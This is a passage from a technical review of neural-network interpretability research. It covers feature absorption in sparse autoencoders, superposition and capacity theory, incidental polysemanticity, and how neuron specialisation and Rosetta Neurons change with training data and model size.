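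*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S but doesn't fire on the word "short". A different latent fires on "short" and also supplies the information about its first letter. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Deleting this second latent made the model worse at identifying the first letter of "short", but deleting it had little effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

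This happens because training penalises activity. Suppose the broad and narrow concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the narrow concept never occurs without the broad one. With a separate latent for each, the SAE needs two active latents at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. If the narrow latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can produce the same vector alone at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is equally accurate and the penalty is lower, so training favours keeping the broad latent inactive when the narrow concept is present.

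Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial dataset of four concepts, one present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. But when one of the rare concepts occurred only with the common one, the common concept's latent stopped firing on those inputs.

At these rates, the broad concept is present in 250 of 1,000 inputs, and a narrow concept is present in 50 of those 250. Two unrelated narrow concepts are present in 50 inputs each.

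| | Firings without absorption | Firings with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Broad latent | 250 | 200 |
| Narrow latent that absorbs it | 50 | 50 |
| Two unrelated narrow latents | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 350 |
| Firing share of the broad latent | 62.5% | 57.1% |

The broad latent's share falls by more than five percentage points. The narrow latents' combined share rises from 37.5% to 42.9%, although none of them fires more often. The network itself has not changed and still represents the broad concept on all 250 inputs.

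The broad latent's share of firings falls further as more narrow latents absorb it. Suppose an SAE has only the broad latent and five narrow ones, which each fire on a different 50 of the 250 inputs. Without absorption, the broad latent has 250 of 500 firings, or half. If two narrow latents absorb it, it has 150 of 400, or 37.5%. If four do, it has 50 of 300, or about 17%. If all five do, it never fires, and the SAE seems to contain only specialists.

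Zhang and Wang describe a related pattern, *feature sharding*, in which latents with nearly the same decoder direction fire in different contexts. The latents for "the" and for possessives are an example. Of the pairs with similar directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. Someone counting firings would treat the latents in such a pair as separate narrow units.

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. Zhang and Wang found that the ten latents that fire most often usually account for more of the activity on an input in sparser SAEs, including in 17 of the 18 combinations of design and size they tested for GPT-2 Small. These findings are compatible because absorption can make a frequent latent fire less often, but the other latents also fire less in a sparser SAE. For example, a latent that fires on 90% of tokens accounts for 0.9% of all firings if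 an average of 100 latents are active per token. If absorption reduces its rate to 70% while the average number of active latents falls to 20, its share rises to 3.5%.

A researcher can look for absorption by training a probe to detect the broad concept, then finding tokens where the probe detects it but the broad latent doesn't fire. Chanin and colleagues also delete latents one at a time to find out which one supplies the missing information. They count a case only if a single latent clearly supplies that information and none of the main latents fire, so they expect their figures to be too low. Their measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it makes its prediction.

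## Why limited capacity produces both kinds

A neuron's role comes from the network's own training, while splitting and absorption change how an SAE describes the network. The main explanation for the mixture of specialist and generalist neurons is that the data contain more useful features than a layer has neurons. Training can then give each of the most valuable features its own neuron, make others share, and leave the rest out. Most of this theory dates from 2022 to 2024 and comes from *toy models*, which are small networks with artificial inputs. A *feature* in a toy model is one number in the input, so the researcher knows which features exist and how often each is present.

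### Toy models of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network that squeezes a list of $n$ features, $x$, into a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h$, and then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$ that represents feature $i$. Training minimises $\sum_i I_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance the researchers assign to feature $i$.

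When five features were present on every input and $h$ had two dimensions, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and ignored the other three. When five equally important features were each present on only 5% of inputs, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

Like the residual stream, $h$ has no activation function, so its individual entries have no special role. Elhage and colleagues therefore applied a ReLU to $h$ as well, which turned its entries into neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common and several when they were rare. At some frequencies in between, the same network had both kinds of neuron.

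A larger network calculated the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were moderately rare, many neurons represented a single feature and some were highly polysemantic. The single-feature neurons tended to represent the most important features. Many neurons also had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for one or more others. Nearly all of their strongest firings would come from the main feature, while weak firings would come from a mixture. The transcoder latent that fired strongly in docstrings and weakly elsewhere had a similar pattern, so limited capacity might explain some of the difference between strong and weak firings.

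Elhage and colleagues expect monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to coexist in real networks too. They are much less certain that the geometry, such as the pentagons, will also appear there.

### Why rare features can share cheaply

If two features are independent and each is present on 1% of inputs, both are present on $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 0.01%, of inputs. Sharing a unit causes trouble only on those inputs.

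*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the error that can result from storing two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1. The network stores the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$, then recovers the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first is present, $h$ is 1, and if only the second is present, $h$ is −1, so the network recovers both features correctly in either case. If both are present, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for each.

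In 10,000 inputs, each feature is present about 100 times, and both are present together about once. Sharing causes about two mistakes, one for each feature. If the network uses the whole dimension for one feature and always outputs zero for the other, it makes about 100 mistakes. In general, the expected squared error is $2p^2$ with sharing and $p$ without, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which each feature is present. Sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, by a factor of 50 when $p$ is 1% and a factor of 5 when $p$ is 10%.

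This depends on the ReLU. Without one, a readout can explain at most half of each feature's variation, however rare the features are, because the other feature always mixes in. Shi and colleagues point out that a poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from the network.

Interference also depends on how common the other feature is. If a feature present on 1% of inputs shares a unit with one present on 30%, they appear together on 0.3% of inputs. This interferes with 30% of the rare feature's appearances but only 1% of the common feature's. Rare features are therefore best paired with other rare features.

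The calculation also assumes that features occur independently. Two features that always occur together would collide every time, even if both are rare. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often occurred together, and let features interfere if they rarely did. This could explain why polysemantic neurons often combine things that have little to do with each other, such as lipstick and wild boars.

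SAE latents seem to differ from neurons in which features they mix. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes mixing in latents to features that often occur together, and derives it from the need to reproduce the network's activity accurately with a limited code. If both accounts are right, neurons should mostly mix features that rarely occur together, while latents should mostly mix features that often do.

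### Capacity and its allocation

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe sharing with a single number for each feature. A feature's *capacity* is the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The numerator measures the length of the feature's direction, and the denominator adds its overlap with every feature, including itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features with equal and opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example, each have a capacity of $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. A feature that the network doesn't represent has a capacity of 0.

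The capacities of all features in a layer with $D$ dimensions add up to at most $D$. To prove this, we can treat the dot products of $w_i$ with every feature's direction as a vector. $C_i$ is the squared cosine of the angle between this vector and the $i$-th coordinate axis. Each such vector is a combination of the $D$ rows of $W$, so they all lie in a space of at most $D$ dimensions. If we project the unit vector along each axis onto that space, $C_i$ is at most the squared length of the $i$-th projection, and these squared lengths add up to at most $D$.

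Training therefore has a fixed budget to divide. The *marginal benefit* of capacity for a feature is how fast the loss falls as that feature gets more of it, $-\partial L/\partial C_i$. If two features both have partial capacity but different marginal benefits, moving a little from the lower to the higher reduces the loss. At the minimum, no such improvement is left, so there must be a common level of marginal benefit with these properties:

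- A feature with a full dimension has a marginal benefit at or above that level.
- A feature with no capacity has a marginal benefit at or below it, even for the first small amount.
- All features with partial capacity have a marginal benefit exactly equal to it.

This argument assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss and that each division of the budget can be achieved by some set of weights. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each extra bit of capacity is worth more than the last, the best division gives some features a full dimension and the others nothing.

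To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solved a network whose neurons square their inputs. Its task is to calculate $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the value of feature $i$. The features are independent and have the same distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected loss is

$$L = (k-1)\sum_i \left(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

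where $k$ is the average of $x_i^4$. The first sum measures errors in how strongly the network responds to each feature, and the second measures interference between features. If each feature is present on a fraction $p$ of inputs, with values spread evenly over a range centred on zero, then $k = 1.8/p$. As features get rarer, $k$ grows and interference matters less compared with the first sum, which fits the collision calculation.

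When each direction has its best length, the marginal benefit is

$$2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2$$

If $k$ is above 3, this falls as $C_i$ rises, so returns diminish and features can share. If $k$ is below 3, it rises with $C_i$ and features can't share. In this network, features can therefore share only if they are present on fewer than 60% of inputs.

### Three features in two dimensions

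Suppose the network has two dimensions for three features, each present on 10% of inputs, so $k = 18$. Two features have a value of 1, and the value of the third varies. Setting the marginal benefits equal, with the capacities adding up to 2, gives these results:

| Value of the third feature | Capacity of the third | Capacity of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
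| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the third feature's marginal benefit is only about 1.4 when it has no capacity, while the other two still have a marginal benefit of 2 with a full dimension each. Moving capacity to the third feature would therefore increase the loss. In the bottom row, the third feature has a whole dimension and the other two share the rest. The third feature shares capacity when its value is between about 0.12 and 1.79. It gets no capacity below that range and a whole dimension above it. If the features were present on only 1% of inputs, the third feature would get no capacity only if its value were below about 0.011, so rarer features share capacity over a much wider range of values.

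When all three values are equal, the directions can be 120 degrees apart. Each has a dot product of −0.5 with each of the other two, so its capacity is $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. Shi and colleagues show what a ReLU readout recovers from this arrangement when features can't be negative. If one feature is present at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two false ones to zero. If two are present at strength 1, the readout detects both, but at half strength. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out, and no readout can distinguish this from an input with no features.

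Scherlis and colleagues also found the same general pattern when they trained versions of their network with ReLU and with GELU, the smooth activation function that GPT-2 uses. The rule fits Elhage and colleagues' network less well. When that network represented six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share dimensions even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

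### Which units should fire most

Capacity theory suggests that common features should get more capacity, because they matter more to the loss if features are equally useful each time they occur. This bears on firing shares, though the theory doesn't directly predict them. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon more frequent, and the other directions moved away from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls rare features natural candidates for superposition and says that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

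Suppose one neuron represents a single feature that is present on 20% of tokens, while another represents ten unrelated features that are each present on 0.1%. The second neuron fires on about 1% of tokens, a twentieth as often as the first. On this account, the neurons that fire most often should usually be monosemantic, and most polysemantic neurons should have low firing shares.

The neurons that fire most can still be generalists, because a common feature such as position in the sentence occurs in every kind of text. The neuron with ten rare features is also a generalist if those features belong to different categories. If a rare feature is valuable enough to get its own neuron, that neuron is a specialist with a low share of firings. Limited capacity could therefore produce the familiar pattern of many specialists that rarely fire and a few generalists that fire often, without making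 those generalists polysemantic.

This prediction is uncertain because some frequent features may hardly help the network's predictions, and some rare ones may help a lot. The solved network doesn't settle whether the prediction is right, because all its features have the same frequency.

Capacity describes the directions that represent features, so two features with a full dimension each can still mix in the same neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons. How many features a neuron mixes also depends on how the directions are grouped. In the network of Elhage and colleagues, features often formed small groups and interfered only with others in their group, so with suitably chosen neurons, each neuron would mix only a few features. In the squared network, all partially represented features belonged to one large group, so any choice of neurons would mix many of them.

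GPT-2 Small offers mixed evidence. Seven of its neurons fire on most tokens, and each could represent a common, useful feature. But six of them push the output in similar directions, which seems to waste scarce neurons.

### The spike at $r = 1$

Jermyn and colleagues tested how far training choices affect the balance between specialist and generalist neurons. Their networks had 1,024 neurons for 512 features, which was enough neurons, but they had to recover the features from only 64 numbers. For each neuron, $r$ is the share of its response that its strongest feature accounts for. In one such network, a plot of $r$ had a sharp spike at exactly 1, and the remaining neurons had a range of lower scores.

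The size of the spike depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. In the run with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one neuron each with $r$ above 0.999, and five had two each. The remaining four had neurons with $r$ between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to most of the features. The theory of capacity describes the best use of limited space, but all the networks reached the same loss, so several very different mixtures were equally good. The learning rate determined which one training found.

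The neurons at $r = 1$ had negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A bias is a number that a neuron adds to its input before the ReLU. If it is negative, a weak input gives no output, so the neuron ignores the slight resemblance between its own feature and others. Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started all biases near −1, at which point no neuron fired and the network couldn't learn, and then let the biases drift slowly upwards until some neurons began to respond. They compared this with several other changes:

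| Change | Neurons with $r$ above 0.999 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | More | About the same |
| Biases that start near −1 | Many at every learning rate | About the same |
| A penalty on total activity | At best, about as many as with negative starting biases | Higher than with negative starting biases |
| More neurons | More, but the fraction peaks at one neuron per feature | Falls until there are as many neurons as features |
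| More frequent features | Fewer once each is present on over 1 in 32 inputs, almost none at 1 in 4 | Not comparable, because the task changes |

Negative starting biases gave a slightly higher loss than ordinary ones in networks with 256 to 512 neurons, but a lower loss in networks with more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues take this as tentative support for the idea that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. On the absolute-value task, networks with more monosemantic neurons had a lower loss, but negative starting biases alone did not reliably produce monosemantic neurons.

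Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of neurons that responded to most features. There were 33 of them when the input had 32 numbers, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128. Each of these neurons was highly polysemantic, but together they had one simple function, which was to raise the output for every feature slightly, in proportion to how strong that feature appeared to be. This corrects for the specialists, which give no output when the signal is weak, even though the feature may be present. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain the polysemantic neurons in networks trained at low learning rates.

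They did not measure firing shares, but their figures allow a rough estimate. A typical input has eight features, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a specialist starts to respond at a strength of about 0.4. That implies about five specialist firings per input. The 65 mixed neurons have positive biases that mostly keep them active. If all of them fire, they account for about 93% of firings, and if only half do, about 87%, although they are only 6% of the neurons. (This leaves out neurons with very small weights, which contribute little to the output but would matter at a threshold of zero.)

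This is the opposite of the prediction that polysemantic neurons have low firing shares. That prediction assumes that each neuron detects one or more features, but these neurons apply a general correction on nearly every input. Language models could have a similar division of labour, though these networks show only that it is possible.

### Incidental polysemanticity

Features can also end up on the same neuron by chance. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), call this *incidental polysemanticity* and show that it can occur even when there are plenty of neurons. The forum post *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same idea, explains the mechanism with a network much like the basic one of Elhage and colleagues, except that it has no biases, each input contains exactly one feature, and training penalises the total activity of the hidden neurons.

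At the start, every feature has a small random weight to every neuron. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them by the same fixed amount, so large weights grow and small ones disappear. As fewer weights remain, a weight must be larger to avoid shrinking to zero, until the feature has just one neuron left, usually the one with the largest weight at the start.

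Two features collide if they start with their largest weight on the same neuron. With $m$ neurons, any given pair collides with probability $1/m$. With $n$ features, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about $n^2/2m$. In about half of these, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one does not stay on the neuron. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, so one feature makes the neuron's activity positive and the other negative. The final ReLU can separate them, so both stay on the neuron.

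For 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, this predicts about 500 collisions, of which about 250 are harmless and persist. With 10,000 neurons, about 25 would persist. Chance sharing becomes unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, which is a million in this example. In the post's experiments with a range of widths, the number of polysemantic neurons matched the prediction fairly well.

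A commenter on the post objected that the result probably depends on the two features never being present together. If they sometimes were, sharing would cause errors and training would tend to separate them. The post's author replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect needed testing.

Results from Jermyn and colleagues' networks give the objection some support. With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, the formula predicts about 128 collisions and 64 lasting pairs, but in the run with the highest learning rate, 508 features had at least one neuron to themselves. Features did occur together in those networks, so sharing a neuron was a disadvantage. But the networks also had biases and no penalty on activity, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

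Another limitation is that only the penalty gives individual neurons a special role in this model, and real networks seldom use one. Lecomte and colleagues report that random noise in the neurons' activity can also cause incidental polysemanticity.

### Telling the two accounts apart

A neuron could respond to two unrelated features because capacity is scarce, because directions are misaligned, or by chance. In a language model, it could also be one of the word-form detectors that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* describes. Records of what makes the neuron fire can't distinguish scarcity from chance, but changing the number of neurons could.

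If scarcity causes sharing, sharing should disappear once there is a neuron for every feature worth representing. If chance causes it, sharing should continue well beyond that point, with the number of shared neurons roughly halving each time the layer doubles in width. This is easy to check in a toy model, but nobody knows how many features there are in a language model, so researchers could not say at what width sharing should stop. A wider layer might also represent new features that a narrower one ignored, which would keep capacity scarce.

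Training the same network from several random starting points gives a second kind of evidence. If chance is responsible, the pairs of features that share a neuron should be different each time. Limited capacity should instead make the same kinds of features tend to share, because the best arrangement depends on their value, their frequency and how often they occur together. This test works only if features differ in those respects, since otherwise many arrangements are equally good and the pairs will vary under either account.

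The post on incidental polysemanticity suggests removing chance sharing by duplicating a neuron, halving the output weights of both copies so that the network's output stays the same, adding a little noise to their input weights, and continuing training. Each copy might then take over one of the original neuron's two features. But the extra neuron also adds capacity, so a successful split would not show whether chance or a shortage of capacity caused the sharing. A fairer test would keep the number of neurons fixed and move one of the features to a neuron that contributes almost nothing. If the features stay apart after further training, and the loss is no higher than in a copy of the network trained equally long without the move, the sharing was unnecessary. If no neuron is free, and every way of separating the two features forces another feature to share or drop out and raises the loss,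 limited capacity is the better explanation.

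## How the mixture changes with training data and model size

Limited capacity and chance can explain why a network has both specialists and generalists, but they don't predict the proportions. Two 2026 studies measured the mixture in trained networks. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with known clusters, so they could check each neuron against the right categories. Dravid and colleagues tracked the neurons that recur in independently trained models, using existing language and vision models with about 80 million to 30 billion parameters. Nobody has a list of the right categories for these models.

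### Networks trained on clustered data

In Abedsoltan and colleagues' first experiment, each input is a list of 60 numbers. The first 25 identify the cluster. An input from cluster 7, for example, has a value near 1 in position 7 and values near 0 in the other 24. The next 25 numbers vary in the same way in every cluster, but each affects the answer in only one cluster. For cluster 7, the answer depends only on position 32. The last ten numbers don't affect the answer, and the network never receives cluster labels.

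A neuron that specialises in cluster 7 should have large weights for positions 7 and 32 and small ones elsewhere. The specialisation score measures this:

$$S_j = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{(w_j \cdot \mu_c)^2 + (w_j \cdot v_c)^2}}{\|w_j\|}$$

Here $w_j$ is the neuron's list of input weights, $\mu_c$ is the average input in cluster $c$, and $v_c$ is the direction that determines the answer there. This $S$ describes the neuron's weights, while the selectivity $S_i$ describes its firings. A neuron with all its weight on one cluster's pair of positions scores 1, and one that divides its weight equally between two clusters' pairs scores 0.71, well below the cut-off of 0.9.

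The second measure, $M$, is the share of a specialised neuron's squared activity that comes from its own cluster. It can differ widely from $S$, because $S$ ignores how a neuron divides its weight between the two positions. For example, a ReLU neuron with all its weight on position 32 has an $S$ of 1, but position 32 varies in the same way in every cluster, so the neuron is equally active on all 25 and its $M$ is 0.04. If the neuron instead has weights of 0.95 on position 7 and 0.31 on position 32, with a bias of −0.8, its $S$ is still 1. However, the bias keeps the neuron off for nearly all inputs from other clusters, so $M$ rises to about 0.96.

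Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks three times with each of four activation functions: the standard ReLU and GELU, and the gated ReGLU and SwiGLU. The fourth column of results is the product of the second and third.

| Activation function | Active neurons (of 4,096) | Specialised, as % of active | $M$ above ½, as % of specialised | Both, as % of active | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
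| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% | 0.005 |

Abedsoltan and colleagues rank neurons by the size of their input and output weights and define the "active" neurons as the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total. When they removed the other neurons and refitted the output weights, the test error was close to that of the full network, so the excluded neurons seem to matter little.

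The ReLU network has the most specialised neurons, about 609, compared with 335 in the GELU network, 180 in the ReGLU network and 144 in the SwiGLU network. It looks the least specialised in percentage terms partly because nearly all its neurons stayed active. Exclusive activity isn't necessary for accuracy. The SwiGLU network made the smallest errors, although its specialised neurons were much less exclusive than those of the ReGLU network.

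Chance can't explain the alignment of the weights. Abedsoltan and colleagues rotated each active neuron's weights in random directions, while preserving the total amount of weight on the first 25 positions and on the next 25. In 5,000 randomisations of each trained network, practically no neuron reached the cut-off. The specialised neurons' average $M$ scores (0.44 to 0.95) are also far above the baseline of 0.04, although that baseline was calculated rather than measured on a randomised network.

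### What happens when the data change

Two further experiments used 50 clusters whose means and predictive directions could overlap. In the first, 99.5% of the specialised ReLU neurons had an $M$ above ½, up from 66%. The proportion of specialised neurons rose from 44% to 75% in the ReGLU network but fell from 58% to 40% in the SwiGLU network. In the second, the answer depended on three directions per cluster instead of one, and 95% of active ReGLU neurons were specialised, all of them with an $M$ above ½. The best activation function for producing specialists therefore depends on the data. The number of clusters, the number of dimensions and the amount of overlap all changed between experiments, so these results don't isolate the effect of any one.

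We have better evidence on when specialisation is useful. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared their networks with a Recursive Feature Machine, a method that learns a single set of important directions for all the data. With one or two clusters, the networks and the Recursive Feature Machine did about equally well. As the number of clusters grew, the networks lost much less accuracy. With enough training data, they even did better than a simpler method that was given each input's true cluster and fitted a separate predictor to each cluster.

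In a separate experiment, Abedsoltan and colleagues grouped inputs by which neurons contributed to the output and fitted a Recursive Feature Machine within each group. This was nearly as accurate as using the true clusters. The pattern of active neurons must therefore contain most of the information about an input's cluster, even though many neurons fail the test for specialisation.

### Why the neurons specialise

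The explanation that Abedsoltan and colleagues offer concerns the start of training. If the initial weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and the neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron then turns towards a direction in which its activity correlates strongly with the right answer. They work this out for a target that follows a cubic curve. Apart from a constant and a sign, the correlation is

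$$\sum_c b_c\, e^{-b_c^2/2}\, \rho_c^3$$

where $b_c$ is the neuron's alignment with the mean of cluster $c$, and $\rho_c$ is its alignment with the direction that determines the answer there.

The sum of cubed alignments is larger when a neuron concentrates on one cluster. If a neuron has an alignment of 0.5 with the predictive directions of two clusters, the cubes add up to 0.25. If it moves all of this alignment to one cluster, the alignment becomes 0.71 and its cube is 0.35. A neuron that mixes clusters is therefore unstable and ends up aligned with one of them. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every random starting point. Each cluster is equally likely, and their bound implies that 196 neurons are enough to cover all 25 clusters with a probability of at least 99%.

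The proof shows why weights align with one cluster, but not why activity is exclusive to it. By the end of training in the proof, a neuron's alignment is about 0.46 with the cluster's mean and 0.89 with its predictive direction. The neurons have no biases and the clusters overlap, so each such neuron responds to every cluster. With 25 clusters, its $M$ would be at most about 0.08. The experiments had biases and well-separated clusters, which probably account for much of the difference.

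This mechanism doesn't depend on a shortage of neurons, since the networks had 4,096 neurons for 25 or 50 clusters. A neuron's cluster depends on chance, as in incidental polysemanticity, but here neurons specialise instead of being shared. The proof applies only to early training with tiny initial weights and unlimited data. Real text is also unlikely to fall into equally common clusters with a simple rule for each.

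### Matching neurons between models

Dravid and colleagues had no known clusters for text, so they looked for neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. They call these *Rosetta Neurons*, a term from *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman et al., 2023), which matched units between vision models. Two models with different designs and training data are unlikely to develop the same arbitrary mixture of features in a neuron, so a neuron that closely resembles one in another model probably responds to something in the data.

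For two language models, the matching works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same text, about 10 million tokens from the Pile. The models divide text into tokens differently, so average each neuron's activity over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share.
2. Calculate the correlation between the activity of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

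Suppose neuron A in the first model correlates best with neuron B in the second, at 0.8, but B correlates at 0.9 with neuron C in the first model. Then A has no match, and B and C form a pair if C also correlates best with B.

The procedure for vision models is similar. It compares a model that generates images with one that analyses them, using 50,000 generated images. Real and generated images gave similar sets of matches, with an overlap of about 0.8, where 1 means identical.

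Step 3 doesn't require a minimum correlation, so the method needs controls to rule out accidental matches. In untrained networks, Dravid and colleagues found few matches and no consistent increase with model size. They also scrambled the order of one trained model's activity. Each neuron kept its usual range of values, but the two models' values no longer came from the same text. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no consistent increase. Heap and colleagues found with SAEs that untrained networks can have units that look selective, but few neurons in untrained networks pass the matching test.

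### More matches, but a smaller share

Larger models had more Rosetta Neurons, but the number grew more slowly than the total number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues describe the relationship as a power law,

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

where $R$ is the number of Rosetta Neurons, $N$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, and $c$ depends on which model families they compare. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models.

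With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons gives $10^{0.6} \approx 4$ times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to about 40% of its former value (32% with an exponent of 0.5, 50% with 0.7). The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. Over that range, an exponent of 0.6 implies about ten times as many Rosetta Neurons and a share about a fifth as large.

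The fits have $R^2$ values around 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), but this is weak evidence because each line has only three to six points, and a line with two adjustable numbers will usually pass close to three steadily rising points. The similarity of the exponents across several families of models is more persuasive. The exponents also stayed in a narrow range when Dravid and colleagues relaxed the matching rule to accept pairs that were among each other's best few matches, and the same pattern held for neurons shared by three families.

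The DINOv3 family of vision models followed no clear power law, although its predecessor, DINOv2, did. DINOv3's training adds constraints that keep the model's intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that these constraints change how neurons represent features. If so, the mixture depends on the training method as well as on size.

### A model based on feature importance

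Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a version of the capacity argument. They rank features by importance, or how much each one helps reduce the loss, and assume that the importance of the feature at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. They also define an *isolation score*, $s_r$, for each feature. In the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly, this is the variation in activity due to the feature divided by the variation due to everything else.

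The best use of $N$ neurons maximises

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta} \ln(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm gives diminishing returns. The solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features ranked above a cut-off $r_0$, and zero for the rest. Features with a score of zero have no neuron mainly to themselves, though the network may still represent them in mixtures.

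Isolation determines whether two models' neurons match. If a feature has the same score $s$ in both models, and the rest of each neuron's activity is unrelated noise, the two neurons have a correlation of $s/(1+s)$. A score of 3 gives a correlation of 0.75, and a score of 99 gives 0.99. Suppose a match requires a score of at least 3, $\beta$ is 2, and the smaller of two networks has a cut-off at rank 100. A network with about four times as many neurons then has its cut-off at rank 200:

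| Feature's rank | Isolation in the smaller network | Isolation in the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

Fifty features reach a score of 3 in the smaller network and 100 do in the larger one. The larger network has four times as many neurons and twice as many matches, so the exponent is ½. In general the exponent is $1/\beta$, so the measured range of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

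Some of a larger network's extra capacity goes to new features, but most of it makes important features cleaner. Dravid and colleagues assume that the number of features a network represents grows at least as fast as its number of neurons. Most of these features are not isolated at all. The researchers therefore predict that matched neurons will become more selective as networks grow, while the other neurons will still respond to mixtures of many features. They call this the *Neuron Polarization Effect*.

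The power law is weak evidence for this explanation, because nobody has measured $\beta$ separately and any exponent between 0 and 1 would have fitted some value of it. Dravid and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the matching procedure recovered the expected exponents, but they gave the artificial neurons the isolation scores that the theory predicts. The simulation therefore shows only that the matching would work if the theory were right. The prediction of polarisation is a better test, because they did not use polarisation to fit the curve.

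### The measured polarisation

Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in the language models with excess kurtosis, which is high when a neuron's output direction points strongly towards a few words. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen 2.5, the average excess kurtosis of Rosetta Neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero.

For the vision models, GPT-5.4 checked whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron showed one coherent feature. The test covered five sets of 100 Rosetta Neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons at each model size. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, the proportion of neurons with one coherent feature rose with model size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others. Showing GPT-5.4 more images per neuron lowered the proportion in both groups, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

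They also checked whether GPT-5.4's judgements could predict a neuron's activity. After seeing a neuron's top 20 images, the model had to pick the next five strongest from a set that also included five images from the bottom half. It classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was fairly easy, though, because it left out images of middling strength.

Both measures support the prediction, but they compare averages of two groups that the researchers defined by matching, so they don't show that the distribution of selectivity has two separate peaks. A continuum in which the more selective neurons are more likely to match would give the same result. A few neurons with very high kurtosis could also raise the average without much change in the others.

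The matching method may also favour selective neurons. Correlation gives most weight to extreme values, so two neurons that share a few very strong firings can match well even if their weak activity differs. The scrambled control shows that this can't create many matches without shared responses, but some broad neurons with real counterparts may still have gone unmatched. This could explain part of the gap in selectivity at any one model size, but it less easily explains why the gap widens as models grow.

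### The shift towards code and mathematics

If larger networks isolate lower-ranked features, more of their Rosetta Neurons should respond to specialised text. Dravid and colleagues tested this in Pythia models. They scored five categories of text by how common each was among the neurons' 20 strongest examples, relative to its share of all tokens.

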